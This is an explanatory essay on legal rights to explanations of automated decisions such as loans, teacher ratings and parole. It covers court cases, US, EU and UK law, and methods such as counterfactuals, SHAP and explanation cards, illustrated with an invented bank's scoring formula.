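The weakness in the court's reasoning is that a score can be wrong even when its inputs are correct. If a programmer at the invented bank had typed 100 instead of 10 as the penalty for a missed payment, the applicant could check every fact in her file and never discover the error. The warnings would not have helped Loomis find such a mistake either, since they are cautions for the judge and contain no information about Loomis's own score.

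Teachers in Houston got further with their lawsuit. Their school district used EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers whose scores were low. SAS kept its code secret, even from the district. The teachers' expert got limited access during the lawsuit but still could not reproduce the scores. Mistakes were also hard to fix, because correcting one teacher's data would have meant rerunning the whole district's analysis, at considerable cost, and could have changed other teachers' scores.

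In May 2017 a federal judge in Texas let the teachers' main due process claim go to trial. He found that they had no meaningful way to check their scores, and so risked losing their jobs by mistake. He rejected some of their other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions. He also did not think that SAS had to publish its code. If the company was entitled to keep it secret, he reasoned, the remedy might be for the district to stop dismissing people based on scores they could not check. The district settled before trial and agreed to roughly that remedy.

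Neither case created a national rule, since *Loomis* binds courts only in Wisconsin and the Houston ruling was a preliminary one by a trial court. The cases also involved different uses of a score. The Wisconsin court believed that COMPAS had only supported a sentence the judge had reached on other grounds, while a low EVAAS score could be the main reason for a dismissal. Still, the Wisconsin court thought people needed to be able to check only the facts that went into a score, while the Houston court thought they needed to be able to check the calculation too. In *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), the American digital rights group EFF goes further than either court, arguing that governments should use only interpretable, explainable and auditable systems for consequential decisions, and that many popular kinds of AI do not qualify.

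### New rules in Colorado and California

Two states are about to require explanations for decisions well beyond lending. In May 2026, after two years of delays and a federal lawsuit, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect (National Law Review, *Colorado’s SB 26-189*, 2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

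The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services when an automated system's output materially influences them. Health providers and insurers have wide exemptions. A deployer must tell people in advance that it uses such a system, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. It must also tell her how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. She can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

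None of this requires the deployer to tell her which facts counted against her. The human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output, but the law does not give her the same access. The attorney general must issue detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and these could fill the gap. Deployers may withhold trade secrets as long as they tell people they are doing so. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, normally after giving the company 60 days to correct a violation.

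A loan applicant in Colorado still learns more from the federal notice than from the state one. Colorado lets lenders use the federal notice to meet both requirements if they add whatever else the state law requires, such as a statement that an automated system influenced the decision.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which the state's privacy agency adopted in 2025, cover fewer systems but require more explanation. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. They don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output and has the authority to change the decision considers the output along with other relevant information. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

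Under California's privacy law, businesses must explain the purpose of automated decision-making technology and how it works before using it, and in many cases must let people opt out. Someone who asks afterwards is entitled to learn why the business used the technology, how it processed her personal information to produce its output, and how the business used that output to decide. This is close to the "logic involved" that European law entitles people to learn about, except that businesses can withhold trade secrets. However, the California law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes most of what a bank collects from people who apply for personal loans, so it is more useful to rejected tenants and job applicants than to rejected borrowers.

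### Britain after the Data (Use and Access) Act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Organisations no longer need a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent before they let a machine make a significant decision. Strict conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

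In return, Article 22C lists safeguards for every significant decision that a machine makes alone. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her give her side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The ICO has long advised that a person who merely applies the system's output, like the clerk at the invented bank, does not count.

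The Act does not specify how much information about the decision is enough. The bank might read Article 22C as requiring only a letter saying that a computer refused the loan. That reading would make the right to contest the decision nearly useless, because the applicant would not know what to dispute. She can still use her right of access, which covers meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take into account the EU court's 2025 ruling on what that information must contain, but they do not have to follow it. The ICO could settle what it expects from banks in its forthcoming guidance.

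In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is pessimistic about how well British law works as a whole. The committee took evidence on AI systems that profile prisoners and flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It found that people often don't know that AI is affecting them, and that when they do, it may be unclear why the system produced its result. Many laws might apply and many regulators deal with parts of the problem, but nobody coordinates them, so some people who are harmed will get no redress.

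The committee also objected that large technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find the faults. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses. These measures would help rejected job candidates in a way that better letters can't, because an employer that bought its software can give only the reasons it can get from the supplier, and the candidates can't make the supplier cooperate.

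### What the refused applicant would learn

American and European law agree that the reasons must be the real ones. The CFPB's interpretation requires factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and the EU court requires the procedure "actually applied". They differ in how much of the decision they cover. An American lender picks out the main facts that counted against the applicant, while a European lender has to explain how it got from her data to the result. The invented bank would owe her roughly the following:

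| Fact | American notice | European explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Her missed payment counted against her | Yes, if it was a principal reason | Yes |
| Her income counted in her favour | No | Yes |
| The figures the bank used for her income and debts | No | Yes, if she asks |
| Which credit agency reported the missed payment | Yes | Yes, if she asks |
| She would have got the loan without the missed payment | No | Perhaps, as a way of explaining the logic |
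| What can go wrong with automated scoring | No | Yes, for consumer credit, if she asks |

A British applicant could ask for most of what the last column lists, but not to hear about risks, because that right comes from the EU's Consumer Credit Directive.

The American notice reaches people who would never think to ask for an explanation. The bank must send everyone it refuses the reasons, or at least an offer to provide them, and the form takes little work to fill in. The European applicant gets a fuller answer, but she usually has to request it, and CK's case shows how long a company can resist giving one.

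The difference matters most when the lender doesn't list the fact it got wrong. Suppose the applicant really earns 36,000 euros, but a clerk typed 30,000. With the right figure she would have scored 60 and got the loan. An American bank might give her missed payment and her debts as the principal reasons. Both are accurate, so she would find nothing to dispute and might spend the next year paying off debt. A European applicant who asked what data the bank had used would see the wrong income.

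## How are the reasons for a single decision worked out?

American and European law both require a bank to give its real reasons for a refusal, but largely let it choose how to find them. The invented bank can find them in its formula. A bank whose model consists of hundreds of decision trees needs software, and two methods have received the most attention. One searches for a small change in the applicant's file that would have got her the loan. The other divides her score among the facts in the file. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal even when both work as intended.

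### The nearest successful application

The first method, counterfactual explanation, comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In the paper's example, a man who earns £30,000 learns that he would have got a loan if he had earned £45,000.

Producing one takes four steps:

1. Run the applicant's file through the model and note the output.
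2. Choose the output she wanted, such as a score of 60.
3. Change the file and run it again, many times over, to find the file closest to hers that gives this output.
4. Report the differences between the two files.

The third step needs a definition of "closest". A thousand euros of income and one missed payment have no common unit, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the typical spread of that feature (their word for an input) and add up the results:

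d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here x is the applicant's real file, x′ is an altered one, and xₖ and x′ₖ are their values for feature k. MADₖ is the feature's median absolute deviation. To calculate it for income, the bank takes the middle income among its applicants, finds how far each applicant's income is from it, and takes the middle of those distances. A few very high incomes hardly affect the result.

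The program then looks for the altered file that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The model's output for the altered file is f(x′), and the target, y′, is the output the applicant wanted. The first part of the sum is a penalty for missing the target, and the second is the altered file's distance from her real one. λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts. The program starts with a low λ and raises it until the output is close enough to the target.

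Suppose the spread of income is 10,000 euros and the program changes nothing else. When λ is 0.01, the best file has an income of 31,000 euros and a score of 55, because the penalty for missing the target is smaller than the penalty for moving further from the real file. When λ is 0.1, the best income is 35,500 euros and the score is 59.5. When λ is 1, they are 35,950 euros and 59.95, and the best income gets closer to 36,000 euros as λ increases.

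Income is not the only thing that could have changed the result. With spreads of 10 for income, 2 for debt and 1 for missed payments, the options look like this:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 36,000 euros instead of 30,000 | 60 | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 |
| Debts of 5,000 euros instead of 8,000 | 60 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 |
| No missed payment instead of one | 64 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |

The bank would therefore tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned 6,000 euros more a year. Yet she may find it much easier to repay 3,000 euros than to earn another 6,000. The spread measures how much applicants differ, so it is a poor guide to what any of them can change.

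The bank also had to choose the spread for missed payments itself, and it chose 1. Most applicants have never missed a payment, so the median deviation is zero, and the formula can't divide by zero. If the bank had chosen 2, the missed payment would be only 0.5 away, and the bank would have given it as the explanation instead of income.

Wachter and colleagues show how a search can go wrong, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. At first they did not adjust for spread, and the search gave one student a race of 0.3, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant Black. When they allowed only those two values, it produced impossible earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Dividing by the spread fixed this, and the search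 then changed the exam scores and left the grades alone. It also changed the race of both Black students among the five examples to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race.

The invented bank could make a similar mistake. If its program were not limited to whole numbers of missed payments, it might report that the applicant should have missed 0.4 of a payment. A file with 0.4 missed payments scores exactly 60 and is just as close to hers as the one with the higher income.

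Researchers still use the same basic formula, with some refinements. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026), a study of credit models, uses a distance measure that handles both numbers and categories. It also keeps protected traits fixed, so the search changes only people's finances.

Giving people several counterfactuals can make the choice of distance matter less. Wachter and colleagues suggest starting the search from different random points, which can lead to different answers, and the bank could tell the applicant about all three changes in the table. But each answer reveals something about the model. If 6,000 euros of extra income and 3,000 euros less debt have the same effect, she can guess that a euro of debt counts twice as much as a euro of income. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal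 Reasons*, warn that enough of these answers would eventually reveal the model, and that companies that want to keep their models secret are unlikely to provide them.

### Dividing up the score

Feature attribution usually starts from the average applicant. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP treats the facts in an applicant's file as players on a team and applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

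The calculation starts with the average score, which is the best guess about a person before any facts in their file are known. It then adds the facts one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. Once all the facts are included, the expected score equals the person's actual score, so the changes always add up to the difference between that score and the average.

For a model that simply adds up its inputs, each share is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, provided that the inputs are independent of each other. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns 35,000 euros, owes 5,000 and has missed 0.2 payments. The average score is then 50 + 35 − 10 − 2 = 73, and the refused applicant's shares are:

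- income: 1 × (30 − 35) = −5
- debt: −2 × (8 − 5) = −6
- missed payments: −10 × (1 − 0.2) = −8.

Together they take her from 73 to 54. The missed payment contributes most to the drop, and income, which came first under the counterfactual method, contributes least.

The calculation is harder if the effect of one fact depends on another. Suppose the bank took another four points off anyone who had both a missed payment and debts above 7,000 euros, and compared the applicant with someone who had neither. If SHAP reveals her debts first, nothing extra happens until the missed payment appears, so the missed payment gets all four points. In the opposite order, the debts get them. SHAP averages over every possible order, which gives each fact two:

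share of a fact = average over all orders of (expected score after revealing it − expected score just before)

Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of dividing the score has all three of the properties they want. The shares must add up to the right total, a missing fact must get no share, and a fact's share must not shrink when the model changes so that the fact contributes more. The method takes a lot of computation. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations of known and unknown facts, so the software has to use samples or shortcuts.

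The method also has to fill in the facts it has not yet revealed, usually with values from other applicants. This can create impossible people, such as someone who has a credit limit of 5,000 euros, owes 2,000 and has used 90% of the limit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) avoids this problem by treating the limit, the balance and the percentage used as a single block.

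LIME, a slightly older method, makes many altered copies of the file and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original, and uses the weights as reasons. Someone has to choose how close a copy must be to count heavily. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, so the weights may not add up to the score or may behave oddly in other ways.

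### Three main reasons for one refusal

The two methods give different reasons for the applicant's refusal because they compare her with different things. Barocas and colleagues explain that a counterfactual measures how far someone is from the line between refusal and approval, while the lists of principal reasons in American credit law usually measure how far she is from an average. Her income is only 5,000 euros below the average, so it accounts for little of the 19-point gap between her and the average applicant. But she needs only six more points for approval, and extra income is the smallest change on the bank's scale that would earn them. Even an average income would have left her at 59, one point short of approval.

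The average can also come from more than one group. The official interpretation of Regulation B lets American lenders compare an applicant with everyone who applied or only with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose people who just passed at the invented bank earn 30,000 euros on average, owe 5,500 and have missed 0.8 payments, which gives them an average score of 61. Compared with them, the applicant's main problem is her debt:

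| Method | Comparison | Income | Debt | Missed payment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (distance) | The pass mark | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | Income |
| SHAP (points) | All applicants | −5 | −6 | −8 | Missed payment |
| SHAP (points) | Applicants who just passed | 0 | −5 | −2 | Debt |

None of these calculations contains an error. Sudjianto and Burakov found a similar reversal in simulated credit records. One refused applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and had used 53% of her available credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the main reason for her refusal was falling behind. They then kept her file and the model the same, but compared her with people who had narrowly passed despite similar payment histories. Those people had used only 27% of their credit on average, so her heavy use of credit became the main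 reason.

The methods can also agree if the bank chooses the comparison to make them agree. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) examines a version of SHAP that compares people with their own counterfactuals. If the bank compared the applicant with a file identical to hers except for an income of 36,000 euros, SHAP would attribute all six missing points to income.

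A factor can have a large share without having decided the outcome. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tested whether the factors ranked highest by LIME and SHAP were necessary or sufficient for a decision. A factor was necessary if changing it changed the decision, and sufficient if no other changes could reverse the decision while that factor stayed fixed. Highly ranked factors often failed both tests.

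A bank may not be able to settle the matter by measuring which explanation is more faithful to the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who has been bankrupt and everyone with an unpaid tax bill, and an applicant has both problems. The explanation "You have been bankrupt" does well on a test of whether the stated reason is enough to produce the refusal, but badly on a test of whether the refusal would disappear without it, because the bank would still refuse the applicant over the tax bill.

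Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who chooses a test has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. They apply this to one American bank's proposed method for selecting the reasons given in refusal letters. The rules and purposes of such letters support some of the choices in the method but do not clearly justify others.

Which explanation to choose also depends on its purpose. Barocas and colleagues see principal reasons as closer to a justification, because they show what counted against a person, while counterfactuals are practical advice. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs the principal reasons. If she lost the most points for her age but a higher income would have made up for them, a counterfactual about income would hide the role of her age. Since "main reason" has no single meaning, a bank that uses the phrase should at least say what it compared the applicant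 with.

### From an explanation to a plan

A counterfactual describes changes to an applicant's file that would have led to a different decision, but the applicant still has to work out how to make them. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) credits Karimi and colleagues with the observation that counterfactuals show people where they need to get to but not how. Methods for finding recourse try to identify the steps.

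Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind treating such explanations as useful advice. One is that changing a fact in the file corresponds to something a person can do. "Earn more" could mean asking for a raise or changing jobs, and a new job would also reset the applicant's length of employment, which many lenders count. Another is that people can judge how hard each change is from the spread of the data. A third is that people can treat the loan separately from the rest of their lives, although few would turn down a job with better health insurance just to keep a credit score up.

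The fourth assumption is that the model will stay the same. Banks retrain their models, so a woman who spends a year following the advice may find that the rules have changed. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the bank must keep even if it changes its model. This would protect applicants, but it would force banks to lend to people they now had good reason to consider risky. A promise that expired after a year or so might be a fair compromise.

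Explanations also tend to treat the outcome as a yes or no, but a lender sets an interest rate too. The changes that would get someone a high-interest loan may differ from those that would get her a low-interest one, and a bank could base its advice on whichever loan earns it the most.

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often standard explanations give people something they can use. They trained models on three public credit datasets and, for each refused applicant, listed the four factors with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, as an American lender might. They then checked whether changing any one of the four could have led to approval, excluding impossible changes such as becoming younger.

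In one of these datasets, with 5,842 home equity credit records, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists for a simple logistic regression model contained no factor that would have led to approval if changed on its own. These figures overstate the methods' failings, because only 41% of the refused people could have got approval by changing one thing. Another 36.8% needed to change several things at once, and 22.2% could not have got approval whatever they did. SHAP did worse on a dataset of 1,000 German loans, where 74.2% of refused people could have got approval with one change but none of the SHAP lists included such a factor.

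Cheon and colleagues propose ranking facts by their responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to each fact that would reverse the decision. At the invented bank, the applicant could reduce her debts from 8,000 euros to any whole thousand from 7,000 to zero. Six of these eight amounts would get her the loan, so debt scores 6/8, or 0.75. If she could realistically earn up to 40,000 euros, five of the ten possible higher incomes would be enough, so income scores 0.5. The missed payment scores zero because she can't undo it. Debt therefore ranks first, though the result depends on the range of incomes the bank considers realistic.

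They would also withhold such explanations from people who can't change the outcome, and alert the developers or a regulator instead. That would spare people useless effort. But someone with no way to get the loan may have the strongest reason to ask what counted against her, so this approach should add to the list of principal reasons rather than replace it.

The bank does not know which changes would be easiest for a particular applicant. To give her advice that fits her life, it would have to collect information about her health, family and career plans, and she might reasonably prefer it to know less. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues that the difficulty of a change is subjective, and describes a program that lets people alter the facts for themselves and see how the prediction changes. The applicant could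 use it to test the effect of repaying part of her debt without telling the bank why she preferred that option. Beretta also wants recourse methods to account for how long each change would take, which would matter to someone who needs the money by the summer.

### What people wrongly infer

Even accurate advice can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her she needs $14,000 in the account. She decides to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

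Her plan relies on assumptions that the bank never confirmed. She assumes that more is always better, so $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000. Günther and colleagues call this monotonicity. She also assumes that the advice is stable and will still apply when she is two years older and earns more. And she may think that people much like her would get the same advice, which the researchers call stability around the input.

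None of this has to be true of a complex model. Cheon and colleagues found a person who had used 99% of his available credit and would have been approved if he had reduced this to 66%, but not if he had reduced it to 55%. Another person, with an income of 4,100 a month, would have been approved only if they had earned at least 581 less. The models had learned irregularities in the data that a loan officer wouldn't defend as reasons for a decision.

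Advice can become outdated even with a model as simple as the invented bank's. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 36,000 euros and borrows 4,000 to buy a car for the commute. Her score is then 50 + 36 − 24 − 10 = 52, which is lower than before she followed the advice.

Günther and colleagues prove that people can learn nothing from a counterfactual about how a flexible model behaves on other files unless it comes with some guarantee of stability. Without one, they know only that one altered file would pass, and the model could decide differently on every similar file. Knowing that a higher value of one feature is better does not solve this, because the other features may still change.

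### Explanation cards

Their solution is an explanation card, a short text that accompanies an explanation and states which conclusions people can draw from it. The organisation that provides the explanation, which has access to the model, has to work these out in advance. The example card for a loan applicant uses old German data, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). It contains roughly the following information:

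- The system refused the loan because the applicant has no savings. She should open a savings account and save 100 DM.
- This will still work if she saves more, as long as she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- Changes in her job, the number of people who depend on her or other circumstances could lead to another refusal.
- Similar applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have saved less than 100 DM get the same refusal and the same advice.

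Hardly anyone would guess the condition about the checking account, and a person who goes to a bank to open a savings account might easily open a checking account too. Without the card, she could follow the advice exactly and still lose the loan.

The model behind this card is a single decision tree, so the conditions are easy to find. Each applicant follows a path of yes-or-no questions to a final group, and everyone in that group gets the same decision. The questions on the path to approval define the range of files for which the advice works. The program finds others who would get the same advice by searching for refused applicants who would all end up in the approved group after making the same change. Such ranges are much harder to work out for a gradient-boosting model, because hundreds of trees contribute to each score.

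Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP. In a prediction of heart disease, a patient aged 43 might have a negative share for age, while patients aged 53 have a share of about zero. A doctor might conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were older. In one of their examples, the model would give him a lower risk, because the shares of other facts also change with age. The doctor's card plots the shares of 50 similar patients, with a band showing how far the prediction moves when only age changes. A wide band means the doctor should not use the plot to infer how the risk would change with age.

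The cards can show that an explanation is unstable but can't make it stable, so an applicant who learns that her advice holds only within a tiny range still has no plan. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the cards, and the one for doctors looks demanding. The cards also describe only the current model, so an explanation may no longer hold after the model is retrained. Still, the loan card rightly puts the burden of checking these assumptions on the bank, which can check them, rather than on the applicant, who can't.

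### Which methods fit the AI Act?

Günther and colleagues suggest that their cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 13 will require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output. A software company could supply the cards to a bank under Article 13, and the bank could use them to write its explanations under Article 86.

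Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compare ten explanation methods with what they think the Act demands. They scored each method from one to five on properties such as mentioning every fact that mattered, mentioning no others, and giving similar people similar explanations. They then weighted these properties by their reading of each article. For Article 86, they also required explanations to be short.

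SHAP scored highest for Article 86, at 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which combines rules with SHAP, scored 0.67. DiCE, a widely used program for finding counterfactuals, also comes to 0.67 by the same formula. It did well on most properties but got only one point for stability, because it can produce different counterfactuals each time it runs. An applicant who asked the bank twice might therefore get different advice.

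The ranking is only a rough guide. ChatGPT produced the first scores, and although Sovrano and colleagues revised every one after reading the research, the results are still their own judgements. They showed that the order of the methods holds when the legal weights change moderately, but this does not test the scores. They gave SHAP full marks for including only facts that influence the result, yet a fact can influence the model's score without being necessary for the refusal. They also rated SHAP as fairly stable, which is true for many models but not for all those that Günther and colleagues examined. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

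Their criteria also leave out whether people can act on an explanation. If the applicant received only her SHAP shares, she would learn that the missed payment had lost her eight points compared with the average applicant, but not that repaying 3,000 euros would have got her the loan. The bank could give her both, along with the conditions under which the advice holds, and the AI Act does not require it to choose.

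## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Suppose the refused loan applicant has never missed a payment, but the credit register has confused her with someone of the same name and recorded that person's missed payment as hers. Without that entry her score is 50 + 30 − 16 = 64, so the bank should have lent to her. The bank's program looks for the smallest change that would have got her the loan, and it finds an extra 6,000 euros of income. This explanation is accurate, because the model would have approved her with that income, but it gives her no reason to suspect a mistake. She may spend a year looking for a better-paid job. If the bank had sent her a list of the facts it used, she would have noticed the missed payment at once.

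Advice to earn more is a form of recourse, which helps someone get a better decision later without challenging the current one. The applicant needs a way to contest the current decision because it was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that computer scientists have neglected contestability mainly because nobody had defined it precisely. They define it and ask what evidence should make an organisation reverse its decision.

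### What makes a refusal wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the aims of the organisation that made it. For example, a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. Most disputes never reach a court, and a bank can hardly dismiss an argument based on its own policy.

Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. A decision is normatively correct if the bank lends to her exactly when y = 1. Nobody can observe y in advance, so the bank must rely on facts about her, x. Let p(x) be the probability that someone with those facts repays, and let τ (tau) be the probability above which the bank is willing to lend. A decision is epistemically correct, meaning right given the evidence, if the bank lends exactly when p(x) > τ.

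The bank doesn't know p(x) either. It has the model's estimate, p̂, and a record of her facts, x̃, which may contain errors. In practice, it lends when p̂(x̃) > τ.

A decision can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with more than an 85% chance of repaying, and 90% of people with the applicant's true record repay. Refusing her is epistemically incorrect, even if she is one of the 10% who would not have repaid.

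Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match what the person would really have done | Ignored facts that would overrule the output |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't match what her true facts support | Wrong input data, or equally good models that disagree about her |
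| Somewhere contestability | The model gives the wrong decision for some file close to hers | Counterfactuals or Anchors that conflict with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some file close to hers, perhaps without affecting any decision | LIME weights that conflict with a sound intuition |

They hold that the lower two levels can't justify reversing a decision, because most models make errors somewhere near almost everyone.

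### Errors somewhere nearby

Many researchers hope that people can find mistakes by comparing explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from the old German credit data. Their model rejected an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 Deutschmarks, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 marks more would get someone a loan.

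The example conflicts with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. This intuition has exceptions, since a bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse someone of 17. But suppose it holds here. Call the applicant's file x and the counterfactual file c, and write d̂ for the model's decision and d for the epistemically correct one, with 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The argument is short:

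1. The model refuses the applicant and approves the counterfactual, so d̂(x) = 0 and d̂(c) = 1.
2. The two files are so similar that they deserve the same decision, so d(x) = d(c).
3. If both deserve a loan, the model is wrong about x. If both deserve a refusal, it is wrong about c.

The model has therefore made a mistake about one of the two files, but we can't tell from the argument which one. The model may have been right to refuse the applicant, and its mistake may be that it would approve a nearly identical person.

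Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case in which a counterfactual explanation exposes an error in the model, but not in the decision being explained. Each person has a single feature between 0 and 1, which equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank lends when the model's estimate is above 0.5. The model wrongly doubles every value below 0.5, so someone at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while someone at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. Telling the person at 0.2 that they would have got the loan at 0.26 exposes the error, but the wrong decision is the loan to the person at 0.26. The refusal was correct because a 0.2 chance of repaying is below the bank's threshold.

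The result for LIME, which gives each fact a weight, is weaker still. If the weight for income is negative, although higher earners are more likely to repay, then the model's estimates must be wrong for some similar applicants, provided that LIME approximates the model closely enough. But every decision about those applicants could still be right. If the bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%, an estimate of 80% instead of 60% doesn't change the decision.

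Anchors produces rules such as "applicants with this type of account who want a loan for more than 31 months are refused". A person might reply that anyone with enough savings should get such a loan. If some people fit both descriptions, the model is wrong about some of them, but that person may not be one of them.

### When equally good models disagree

The bank could have trained its model slightly differently and got one that is just as accurate overall but is wrong about different people. Computer scientists call a group of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

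Suppose the bank trains 100 of these models, and 70 would refuse the applicant while 30 would approve her. If she deserves a refusal, 30 models are wrong, and if she deserves a loan, 70 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance of an error is at least the share of models in the smaller group. They want organisations to tell people how much such models disagree about them.

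They count this disagreement as evidence that can justify a reversal, which seems too strong. The smaller group can never exceed half, and the 30% is the chance that a randomly chosen model errs, not the chance that this refusal was a mistake. Disagreement shows that the result depended partly on arbitrary choices in training, which is a good reason for a person to look at the case again.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. Providers would give deployers a tool that measures how much models of similar accuracy disagree about each person, and deployers would involve a human when the disagreement is high. A provider can build the tool by retraining its model on different samples of the past cases and with different settings. Using data on American defendants from the COMPAS program,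 they compared retraining with an exhaustive search that found over two million decision trees of similar accuracy. For 52% of the people, at least one of these trees disagreed with the others. Retraining produced only 500 trees but found disagreement for 48%.

Models can also disagree much less often. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 simple models to predict whether people leaving Catalan prisons would return. They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of these people, and two models picked at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned people whose risk scores were close to the threshold. The researchers had required every model to have similar error rates for different groups and to lower the risk score when a prisoner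 made progress, which may have made the models more alike.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, which they call a "built-in appeal". Among people who did not reoffend, this reduced the share wrongly labelled as likely to do so from 43% with one simple scoring model to 28%. It also raised the share of reoffenders who were missed from 17% to 31%. The proposal rests on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, who is harmed when a model overestimates the risk. A bank has less reason to approve every loan that at least one of its models would approve, because bad loans lose it money and leave borrowers in debt.

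### A wrong entry in the file

Wrong data is a much stronger ground for reversal. The applicant has to prove that her record is wrong and that the correct record would have led to a different decision. Removing the missed payment raises her score from 54 to 64, so she succeeds. If the only error had been that the bank overstated her debts by 1,000 euros, the correct score would have been 56, and the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues' argument assumes that the model is right about the corrected file. The bank can't easily deny this, because doing so would cast doubt on the model it used to refuse her.

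It can be very hard to show that an error mattered if the model is secret. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board turned him down, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. The official who filled in the questionnaire had wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether Rodríguez appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues" (question 19). Neither he nor the board knew how much that answer counted toward his score.

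Rodríguez worked it out by comparing his results with those of other prisoners. He found one whose answers matched his except for question 19. Another prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when his answer to that question changed from "yes" to "no" on reassessment. The official then agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change. Rodríguez now had the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues ask for, but no one with the power to rerun the assessment did so, and he faced the board again in January 2017 with the same high score.

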